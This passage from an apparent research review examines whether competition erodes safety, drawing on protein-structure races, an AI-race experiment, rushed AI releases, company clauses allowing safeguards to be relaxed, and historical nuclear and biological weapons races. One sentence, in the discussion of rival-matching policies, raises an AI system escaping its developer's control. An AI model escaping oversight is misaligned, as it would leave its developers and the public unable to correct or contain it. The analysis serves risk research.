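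Restraint that lasts for decades can still end. The Carnegie Endowment reports a surge of interest in nuclear power from technology companies looking for electricity to run AI. Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima and later restarted some. Sandberg writes of his examples that "none of the bans have been watertight", and expects that somebody will eventually develop cheap, deadly technologies regardless of the law.

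Like Bostrom, he still thinks the order in which technologies arrive matters, and he proposes speeding up those that reduce risk and delaying those that increase it. A temporary halt is useful for this even if everyone knows it will end.

Grace similarly criticises treating any delay short of forever as no delay. If restraint cut the yearly chance that someone would build a technology from 5% to 1%, the chance that it existed after twenty years would fall from 64% to 18%. The completion conjecture could still be true in the long run, but most people would care a great deal about those twenty years.

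### The size of the prize

None of AI Impacts' three cases offered anyone power over a rival. Cheap electricity and a cooler climate are valuable, but a country that goes without them doesn't risk conquest. Many people expect advanced AI to bring a decisive military or economic advantage, which rival states have strong reason to seek. The abandoned weapons Maas describes are a closer comparison, but the states that gave up death dust were also building nuclear weapons, and major powers still had nuclear weapons when they signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons.

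Korzekwa replied in 2023 that the benefits in the three cases were enormous even by the standards of AI, which then attracted about $100 billion in funding a year. But he was comparing benefits spread across the world with money from investors who expected to keep the returns. Korzekwa himself expects developers to capture the value of AI more easily than anyone could capture the value of nuclear power or geoengineering.

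Grace answers that a prize attracts people only if they expect to survive winning it. In one of her games, a side that builds loses 1 unit by doing so, and if it builds alone it takes 10 from the other. But if either side builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose 10 and neither takes anything. A lone builder therefore loses 1 on average, which makes this another assurance game.

In Grace's game, building alone is worthwhile if the risk of disaster is below 45%, but a larger prize raises that threshold. If the winner gained 30 and a disaster still meant losing 10, building alone would be worthwhile at any risk below 72.5%. Leaders who expect a great deal from AI may therefore accept dangers that would have deterred them from any of the technologies in AI Impacts' cases.

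Partial restraint may also be less useful for AI. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so a policy that prevents most plants prevents most of the waste. Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone, in which case restraint as effective as that on nuclear power would not be enough. When Make Sunsets ignored the opposition to geoengineering, its few balloons did not noticeably change the climate. A company that ignored a ban on dangerous AI might do far more damage, although it would need a data centre, which is much harder to pay for and hide than a few balloons.

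## Does competition make researchers and companies less careful?

Most models of AI races assume that developers take less care when a rival is close. The best evidence on whether competitors behave this way comes from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. There is much less evidence on AI, and some of it comes from anonymous employees.

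### What coming second costs a scientist

Structural biologists who want to publish a new protein structure must first upload it to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The archive hides the structure until about the time the paper appears, usually two to six months later. Two teams can therefore solve the structure of the same protein without knowing about each other, and the release dates show which came first.

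*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found 1,611 of these races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of projects. The losing team had already finished its work, so any difference in how the two papers fared should mostly reflect the reward for being first. Hill and Stein found the winners very hard to predict from the teams' records, though not random.

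Teams that lost the race got less credit, but still a substantial share. The second paper was 2.6% less likely to be published at all, and it received 21% fewer citations, or 44% of the pair's total. Most of the citation gap arose because the second paper appeared in a less prestigious journal. When Hill and Stein controlled for the journal, the gap was only 4%.

They also asked 822 structural biologists to imagine having just finished a very promising project. The middle column of this table covers the real cases most like that scenario, in which one team published in a leading journal and the other learned early that it had lost.

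| | All projects | Most similar projects | What scientists expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being beaten between submission and publication | 3% | 8% | 27% |
| Chance that the beaten paper still comes out | 85% | 98% | 67% |
| Citations lost relative to the winner | 21% | 14% | 59% |

Scientists estimated a 27% chance of being beaten and a 59% loss of a paper's citations if that happened, which is an average loss of about 16%. In the most similar real cases, the average loss was about 1%. If scientists rush because they fear being beaten, many are responding to a danger they greatly overestimate.

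Their fear has some basis, though. The table covers only teams beaten at the last moment, and teams beaten earlier fare worse. Those that lost before uploading their structure but carried on received 28% fewer citations than the winners, and those that gave up do not appear in the data. Over the following years, beaten scientists also received 20% fewer citations for their later work, and beaten newcomers 34% fewer.

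Teams usually did not rush once they knew they had lost. Those beaten before uploading their structure took 1.4 years longer to finish than those beaten afterwards. They also added more structures, wrote more about what the protein does, and often used the winner's structure to help build their own. The pressure to rush is therefore greatest while a team still thinks it can win.

### Faster work and poorer structures

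*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), a companion study, examined whether the pressure makes the science worse. Hill and Stein used the archive's technical scores, which show how detailed the experimental data are and how well each structure fits them. They also estimated each protein's potential by predicting its citations from facts scientists knew before starting, such as which organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of estimated potential with those at the 10th.

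The high-potential proteins were about 60% more likely to be in a race. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower. Much of the quality gap remained when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, so careless scientists choosing important proteins can't explain all of it.

Important proteins might be harder to work on. Allowing for their size and complexity reduced the quality gap by only about 10%, but those measures could miss some of the difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural-genomics groups, which are publicly funded to map as many different proteins as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures and have much less reason to race. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should fall as steeply with potential for these groups as for everyone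 else.

Among structural-genomics groups, quality fell much less steeply as a structure's potential rose. The difference between these groups and other teams suggests that competition lowers the quality of high-potential structures by 0.4 standard deviations and shortens the work by more than four months. If the scores follow a bell curve, that drop in quality would move a median structure to about the 34th percentile. The true effect could be larger, because structural-genomics groups may care somewhat about priority too. But the estimate assumes that hidden difficulties affect both kinds of team equally.

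Structures that really were in a race took about five months less to finish than others, but their quality was almost the same, which fits less neatly with the other results. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and that an actual race is a poor measure of that fear because teams often don't know they are in one. So they also compared human proteins, which attract more competition because of their medical uses, with proteins from other organisms. Scientists finished the human ones about two months sooner, and the quality was 0.2 standard deviations lower. This supports their explanation, provided that human proteins don't differ in some other way that lowers quality.

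Hill and Stein tested cause and effect more directly with a survey experiment that asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told some, chosen at random, that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing, and told the others that almost certainly nobody was. Those told of a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, but their score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4% lower. Scientists seem much more willing to admit that they would hurry than that they would skip a check.

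The 8,237 researchers surveyed gave broadly similar answers across ten fields, though fewer than one in ten of those invited took part. According to the study's registry entry, *Competition and Quality in Science*, the fields were large and mostly experimental. The results may therefore apply less well to software, where a developer can often fix a mistake without starting again.

A poor protein structure is expensive to fix because the next team usually has to grow new crystals and repeat the experiment. Later teams recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The upper figure includes every repeated structure, even those that scientists may have repeated for other reasons.

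### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them up to play rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe step moved a player forward 1 place and an unsafe step 1.5. Unsafe steps also paid more at once:

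| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Each race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or the two players shared it if they tied. But anyone who won or tied might then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, for example, a player who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

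Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before the experiment, but the results did not support them. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, to predict who would play unsafely, but it did not. They added the 10% group later.

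Among the other patterns in the choices of 338 participants, the clearest was that players copied each other. This finding was exploratory, which makes it weaker evidence than a prediction that comes true, because anyone who examines enough patterns will find some that arose by chance. In the most detailed analysis, when two players had been level and one had just chosen safe, an unsafe move by the other multiplied the odds that the first would choose unsafe next by about 1.8. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

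The rules help explain why. Suppose the maximum risk is 90%, the race lasts nine rounds, and both players always play safe. Each earns 59. If one player plays unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, and can expect about 99. The other is left with 8.6. The other player could restore the tie by also playing unsafe once, and would then expect 54. Copying a rival can therefore be sensible, and needn't show that people panic under pressure.

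The evidence is weaker for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. After both players had chosen safe, those further ahead were less likely to choose unsafe next. But this result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant (*p* = 0.113) when the analysis left out each player's first move. For players who had just chosen unsafe while their rival chose safe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

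Fernández Domingos and Han also built a simulation in which successful strategies spread. Always playing unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10%. At 60%, the best strategy was to start unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to start safe and then copy. Every participant in the experiment had a rival, so it shows how people behave within a race, but without a comparison group of people working alone, it can't measure how much less careful the race made them. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI accident could hurt many others.

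### Hurried releases

Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that races push companies to deploy AI before testing it properly. Google's response to ChatGPT is the best-known example. Google had announced its LaMDA chatbot technology in May 2021 but had let the public try it only in a limited form. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

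Google's promotional material for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope. When the error came to light, the market value of its parent company, Alphabet, fell by about $100 billion in a day. What happened inside the company is less certain, but Bloomberg reported in April 2023, based on internal documents and interviews with current and former employees, that staff had warned that Bard was not ready. Google did take some care, calling Bard an experiment and giving it to selected testers first.

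When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a safety report in which it named racing and falling safety standards as a particular concern. It had asked forecasters how to avoid speeding up the race, and one of their suggestions was to wait another six months before releasing the model. OpenAI had already spent more than six months on safety work, and it went ahead with the release.

Later accounts suggest that testing became much shorter. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported, mainly from unnamed employees, that OpenAI had squeezed the final safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week. The company said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times, also citing anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers now had days for checks that had once taken months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing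 more efficient, partly through automation.

Named sources support some of this. METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 model before its release that month, reported that it had done so in a relatively short time. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation only weeks later. The documentation was late, but the tests may have been finished on time.

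A shorter test is not necessarily a worse one. The structural-genomics groups seldom stopped to write a paper, so they uploaded their structures more than a year sooner than other scientists did, and the structures were of equal or better quality. AI companies might likewise save time by automating tests or reusing results from a similar model. To show that they have become less careful, one would need to know which checks they dropped or which faults they missed.

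Companies have also sometimes waited because of safety concerns. Time reported that Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a few days in February 2025 while staff checked whether it could help someone make biological weapons. The delay shows that competition did not always override a safety concern. But Anthropic gave up little by waiting, so the delay is weaker evidence of what a company would do when much more was at stake. The four months that Anthropic spent on safeguards for its Mythos models in 2026 are stronger evidence.

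### Permission to match a rival

Some companies' written policies allow them to relax their standards. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out what safeguards its most dangerous models need. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

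Anthropic had a similar provision before OpenAI did. A footnote in the October 2024 version of its responsible scaling policy said that the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival was already endangering the world without equivalent ones. The company reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small.

That reasoning works best for deliberate misuse. If a criminal can already get instructions for a cyberattack from one model, a second model that gives the same instructions adds little danger. The reasoning works less well for accidents, because a second AI system that might escape its developer's control is a new danger even if another such system already exists. OpenAI's condition about overall risk ought to rule out such cases, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the condition was met.

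These clauses are good evidence that companies expect their rivals' behaviour to affect their own standards, but they do not show that any company has lowered its standards for this reason. A company that follows such a rule starts safe and then copies its rival, which was the strategy that did best in the simulation at a 90% maximum risk. With this strategy, one careless company, or one mistaken belief about a rival, can lower standards everywhere.

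### What experts think

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Of the 24 risks the experts rated, "competitive dynamics" tied with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest average severity, 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual, and about 7% if they took practical, affordable precautions.

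These percentages are opinions, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. The survey also defined competitive dynamics as a race that raises the risk of companies releasing unsafe systems, so the experts were assuming the effect on safety and judging how much harm such a race might do. And "catastrophe" covered outcomes as different as a million deaths and a financial loss of $100 billion, which is about what Alphabet's shareholders lost on paper in a day over Bard.

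The experts rated severity only for risks they knew well. When Saeri and colleagues asked the whole group to name their three greatest concerns, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers. The high rating is a reason to study the problem, but it adds little to the evidence that competition has made any particular company less careful.

### Telling cause from coincidence

Even if AI companies spend less time on testing than they did in 2023, competition may not be the reason. Competition has grown since then, but companies have also gained experience and made more use of automated tests. They also release models more often, so each may differ less from the one before. Any of these other changes could shorten testing.

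A better study would use rival releases that a company did not expect. Suppose a company plans eight weeks of tests for each of its models. It usually finishes in seven weeks when no rival launches anything, but in five when a rival surprises it halfway through. The surprise would then account for two of the three lost weeks, because the tests usually finish a week early anyway. Researchers would need many such cases, as well as the testing plans the company wrote before it knew about the rival.

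Google's quick release of Bard after the surprise of ChatGPT is probably the best evidence that competition changed an AI company's behaviour. Google had kept similar technology largely to itself for a year and a half, then announced a public product within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release. But this is only one case, and although it shows that Google moved sooner, it doesn't show how many safety checks, if any, Google dropped.

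Researchers would also have to measure the results, as Hill and Stein did with protein structures. They could count the serious faults that users found after each release and compare rushed models with others of similar ability. This would miss faults that had not yet caused trouble. A dated list of the checks a company had planned, noting which ones it skipped and why, would be more useful. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could keep such a list.

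## Was the feared rival really racing? Nuclear and biological weapons

Structural biologists greatly overestimate how likely a rival is to beat them, and governments have made similar mistakes about weapons. The United States built the atomic bomb to get ahead of a German programme that never became a serious attempt to make one. It later hurried to deploy long-range missiles because it expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds, when it had only a handful. But sometimes the rival really was racing. The Soviet Union was already working on a hydrogen bomb when American scientists proposed that nobody build one, and it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing a treaty banning such weapons.

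### Germany's uranium project

Leo Szilard had good reason to fear a German bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and some of the world's best nuclear physicists still worked in Germany. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014), many people thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the American project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American bombs would be ready.

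Compton had no intelligence about German work, but he was right about what the Germans knew. *New light on Hitler's bomb* (Karlsch and Walker, 2005) describes a German army report of February 1942 that estimated how much material a bomb would need. The figure was close to the Allies' estimate of three months earlier. Compton was wrong to assume that a government with the same knowledge of physics would make the same decision.

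Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, traces the German decision to December 1941, when the invasion of the Soviet Union was stalling and the economy was under strain. The army's head of weapons research told the institutes that uranium work was justified only if it was certain to produce something useful in the foreseeable future. The army then cut its funding and handed control to a civilian research council.

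In early June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the project's best-known physicist, met Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Heisenberg and his colleagues thought a bomb was possible in principle but would come too late to affect the war. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* treats this famous meeting as only confirming the low priority the project already had. Compton wrote his warning about two weeks later, so American fear was near its peak just as Germany gave up on a bomb.

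A few dozen scientists remained, spread around the country, many of them working on uranium only part of the time. Reed counts about 20 experimental reactors in Germany by the end of the war, compared with about 60 in the United States, and says the Germans never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Rainer Karlsch disputes this. He thinks a team under the army physicist Kurt Diebner may have got a reactor to work briefly, and that the same team tested a small nuclear device in March 1945. Other historians have contested the claim, and even Karlsch and Walker say the device could not have won the war.

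After the war, some of the German physicists claimed they had held back for moral reasons. British officers secretly recorded ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* uses the transcripts to show how this story took shape. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the others they had failed because they did not want to succeed. Erich Bagge privately called that absurd. Heisenberg said he was glad to have worked on a reactor instead of a bomb, but he also said they would not have dared to ask the government for 120,000 workers in 1942. Cost and time explain the decision well enough without any moral refusal, so it counts as abandonment rather than restraint.

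### How the Allies found out

The Allies were slow to learn what Germany was doing, partly because of their own secrecy. The Manhattan Project, which was building the American bomb, told ordinary military intelligence nothing about atomic energy, so intelligence officers would not have recognised the signs of a German bomb programme. The army did not create a unit to look for German scientists, documents and uranium until late 1943. The unit, code-named Alsos, followed Allied troops through Europe.

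British intelligence had better sources, including a spy at a German scientific publisher. By the end of 1943 it had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. Heisenberg's movements were easy to follow, and nobody seemed to be building the factories a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely. But he refused to rely on that conclusion until someone had explained away every sign to the contrary, including reports that Germany had enough uranium.

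In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of Alsos, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one within a reasonable time. Groves still wanted more proof. In April 1945 Alsos found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore near Stassfurt, most of the ore available in Europe, and Groves reported that this seemed to rule out a German atomic bomb during the war.

### Why the work went on

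Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the project because he wanted to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany was not building one, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. The chief of intelligence at Los Alamos insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving, so his colleagues could not learn from his example.

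In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls the reasons other scientists gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide what to do with the bomb.

The project had also acquired other purposes. Rotblat heard Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the real point of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, and the United States used the bomb on Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme. About 70 scientists signed Szilard's petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender, but it never reached him.

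Walker thinks that without the fear of a German bomb there would have been no American bomb in the summer of 1945, and no nuclear arms race immediately afterwards. Belfield (2022) suggests in *Are you really in a race?* that the scientists may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. He wonders whether governments could have agreed to control the weapons if they had first appeared after Stalin's death in 1953.

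The first claim is easier to accept than the second. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American economic output in its most expensive year, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime. But physicists everywhere had known about fission since 1939. If nobody had built a bomb during the war, the United States and the Soviet Union might have raced for one in the 1950s, each correctly believing that the other was racing too.

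### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Most American experts had thought 1953 was the earliest likely date, so this time they had underestimated their rival. Some scientists and officials wanted to respond by developing the hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super", which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, what to do.

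In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) asked for more material for ordinary atomic bombs. It also estimated that a determined effort to build the Super had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years. All eight members present nevertheless advised against making that effort.

They disagreed about what the United States should do instead. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, signed an annex saying that nobody should ever build the weapon and that America could set an example by declining to. They thought America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with if the Soviet Union built one anyway. In a second annex, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed that the United States invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to develop one. They argued that the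 pledge could work even without inspectors, because a country that broke it would have to test its bomb, and others could probably detect the preparations or the explosion from a distance.

At his 1954 security hearing, Oppenheimer said that technical difficulty had not been the reason for the committee's advice. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that when a lawyer pressed him on the word "never", he replied that the committee could not have meant unqualified and permanent opposition. He admitted, though, that the annex opposed the whole programme and not just a crash effort. Whatever the committee's reasons were in 1949, Oppenheimer, its chairman, dropped his opposition after Teller and Ulam found a better design in 1951.

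Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. According to later accounts, his final meeting with his advisers lasted about seven minutes, and he mainly wanted to know whether the Russians could build one. His advisers said they could. In fact they were already trying. Soviet physicists had been studying the idea since 1946, and a group that included the young Andrei Sakharov had worked on it since 1948. The two countries' main tests were:

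| Date | Country | Type of bomb | Yield in megatons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | First full hydrogen device, too large to use as a weapon | 10.4 |
| 16 November 1952 | United States | Very large atomic bomb | 0.5 |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Atomic bomb with some hydrogen fuel | 0.4 |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Hydrogen bomb | 15 |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | First full hydrogen bomb | 1.6 |

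Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued that the United States could safely have waited to develop the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet bomb of 1953 was less powerful than the atomic bomb the United States had tested nine months earlier. York thought that if the Americans had started a full effort only after the Soviet test, they would have had hydrogen bombs at about the same time as the Soviet Union or soon after. Meanwhile, they would have had roughly ten times as many atomic bombs as the Soviets.

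Sakharov doubted that American restraint would have stopped his government. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, would have seen it as a trick or a sign of weakness and pressed on either way. York and Sakharov could both be right, since an American delay might have been safe but achieved nothing.

An agreement not to test had a better chance, because neither side would have needed to trust the other's word. Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, urged the government in 1952 to postpone the first hydrogen test and propose such an agreement. He later said the test had ruled out the only kind of deal he thought possible with the Soviet Union. Stalin died four months after the test, and nobody knows whether he or his successors would have accepted. Under the proposal, a country could also have prepared a bomb in secret and then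 broken the agreement with a head start.

As with the atomic bomb, hardly anyone quit after losing the argument against the hydrogen bomb. Belfield notes that several scientists who had opposed the weapon went on to help with it. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear planner who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, believed that the only person to quit was his father, who designed factories.

### The missile gap

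Ellsberg took part in a race that turned out to be imaginary. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent in about half an hour. The Soviets launched the satellite Sputnik in early October. In November a panel of government advisers warned in the Gaither Report that the United States was falling dangerously behind.

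Ellsberg spent the summer of 1958 at RAND, where he read secret Air Force and CIA estimates that the Soviet Union would have several hundred ICBMs, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1961. A force that large could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the United States unable to strike back. Ellsberg and another young analyst did not join RAND's generous pension scheme because they doubted they would live long enough to collect a pension.

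The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American Army and Navy intelligence doubted the high estimates but had little influence. Spy planes had found no large missile force, but they had photographed only part of the country. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

Satellite photographs settled the question. By September 1961 the official estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Ellsberg remembered it as four missiles, all at one site, compared with about forty American ones. On either figure, the gap favoured the United States. Ellsberg concluded that Khrushchev had deliberately passed up his only chance to build a force that could disarm America. He now doubted everything he and his colleagues had assumed about Soviet intentions.

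The discovery did not end the build-up. In October 1961 a senior defence official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was well ahead, but the government went on to deploy more than a thousand ICBMs. Belfield thinks the speech humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force, and by about 1970 it had the lead in ICBMs that the Americans had earlier wrongly feared.

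The size of the false alarm's effect is debatable. Belfield estimates that it brought American ICBMs forward by about five years. But his chronology includes a failed American test in June 1957, before the first successful Soviet test and the Gaither Report. The United States was therefore already developing these missiles. Fear of the gap better explains why it built so many so quickly than why it began developing them.

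American intelligence had made a similar mistake about aircraft a few years earlier. It expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviet Union's new M-4 bomber could not reach the American mainland, and Belfield reports that the Soviets had only 30 of them in 1956 and never made more than 93.

### A treaty and a secret programme

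With biological weapons, the United States made the opposite mistake. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the country would give them up regardless of what others did, destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research. His advisers considered the weapons unreliable and of little use to a country that had nuclear ones. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

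Governments then agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, but it had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its programme, which became the largest any country has had. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of weapons institutes and factories disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Biopreparat and the laboratories of the defence and agriculture ministries together employed about 60,000 people at the programme's peak, according to common estimates.

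Belfield sees this as another false race, with the Soviet Union as the mistaken side. Soviet leaders thought the Americans were ahead in genetics and assumed that they would cheat too. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has suggested that the United States may have encouraged this belief by passing on false reports of secret weapons work through a double agent.

Fear was probably not the only reason for the Soviet biological weapons programme. The programme dated from the 1920s, so it did not begin in response to Nixon's announcement. Belfield points out that a large network of institutes had an interest in its growth and could lobby for it. Some Soviet biologists also saw weapons work as a way to get money for modern genetics, which their government had suppressed for years.

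The West found out about the Soviet programme very late. In April 1979 at least 66 people died after a leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Then in 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain and described it. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed and ordered it to end. Governments later spent years negotiating an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the convention still has no inspectors.

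### Did restraint still serve the United States?

The Soviet Union cheated for about two decades, yet the United States probably lost little by keeping its promise not to develop biological weapons. Soviet leaders already believed there was an American programme, so a real one would not have given them a reason to stop. Having biological weapons also does not protect a country from someone else's, and the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Falling behind in biological weapons did not threaten it with defeat, whereas a German monopoly on the atomic bomb could have lost the Allies the war.

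Renouncing biological weapons also removed the risk of an American accident like the one at Sverdlovsk, and it gave other governments one less reason to start programmes of their own. More than 180 countries have joined the convention. When the Soviet programme came to light, the United States could condemn it as a violation, which would have been difficult if it had been running a similar one.

But American restraint did not protect the people of Sverdlovsk, and the treaty probably made the West slower to prepare defences against a threat it thought had shrunk. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had to help pay to secure the old laboratories and find civilian work for their scientists. The decision still looks like a good one overall, but it was good partly because America had a more powerful substitute. It is therefore little evidence of whether a country could safely give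 up a weapon that would let a cheating rival dominate it.

### Was it reasonable to assume the worst?

Belfield wants people who fear an AI rival to remember Szilard and Ellsberg, and to make sure they are really in a race before they start racing. One reader of his post replied that this was hindsight, because in 1942 nobody in America could rule out a Nazi atomic bomb, and the consequences of being wrong were so terrible that building one was the right decision. Belfield largely accepts this, and calls the scientists "arguably right" given what they knew. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) is firmer, and calls them "surely right" to lead the effort in 1942.

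A simple calculation can support building a weapon first even when the rival might fail. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a rival's monopoly would do 100 units of harm, and that building the weapon first would prevent that harm but do 20 units of its own. Building first then does less expected harm if the rival is more than 20% likely to succeed. On these numbers, a government that put the chance at 50% in 1942 should have built the bomb, even though its estimate turned out to be wrong.

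By the same calculation, the Manhattan Project should have stopped if the chance of a German bomb had fallen to 5% by the end of 1944. Groves wanted the chance to be practically zero, but intelligence can hardly ever prove that something does not exist. The worst case is a good reason to start a project only if evidence against it can also be a reason to stop. By 1944 the project had too many other purposes for such evidence to stop it. The same was true of the missile programme after 1961.

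The four cases here also don't show that people usually overestimate their rivals. Another reader objected that Belfield drew his lessons from two cases that supported them and only briefly mentioned those that did not, such as the Soviet atomic bomb, which arrived years earlier than expected. Belfield replied that he meant his cases as cautionary tales, not statistics, and that he would like someone to count how often each error happens. The four cases have a similar bias, since historians remember them partly because somebody was badly wrong.

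### What secrecy conceals

Secrecy contributed to both kinds of error. It let Khrushchev bluff about missiles he did not have and let Biopreparat hide its laboratories. Governments also misled themselves by keeping secrets from people who worked for them. Groves's intelligence problem began with secrecy inside the Manhattan Project, and the American government classified the 1961 missile estimate so highly that many of the people planning for a Soviet attack could not read it.

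More openness would have helped during the missile gap, because the truth was reassuring, but during the Second World War it might have done harm. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, explains that much of the project's secrecy was meant to keep Germany from discovering it, and that he could find very little published on whether this worked. But Karlsch and Walker report that German scientists still believed they were ahead at the end of the war. If Speer had known in 1942 what the Americans were about to build, he might have found the money for a German bomb, and the Americans would then have had a real rival.

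How much a government can learn by searching for a rival's secret programme depends on the technology. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the programme exists, then searches and finds nothing. If the search had a 95% chance of finding a real programme, the chance that one exists falls to about 5%. If the search had only a 50% chance of finding it, the chance is still about 33%. An atomic bomb needed huge factories and an ICBM needed a large launch site, so failing to find them was strong evidence that they were not there. A biological weapons institute can look like a vaccine factory, so finding nothing is much weaker evidence.

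Software is also hard to check from outside and easy to exaggerate. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites the engineer Missy Cummings's warning that a country could fake an advance in AI, and that others might then spend heavily trying to match it. Belfield suggests watching for leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing, and tracking government spending and the location and use of computing power. These signs would probably reveal a new Manhattan Project. Computer use may be the hardest of them to check, because a rival could quietly repurpose machines it already had for ordinary business.

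## Do research pauses last? Recombinant DNA, dangerous flu viruses and mirror bacteria

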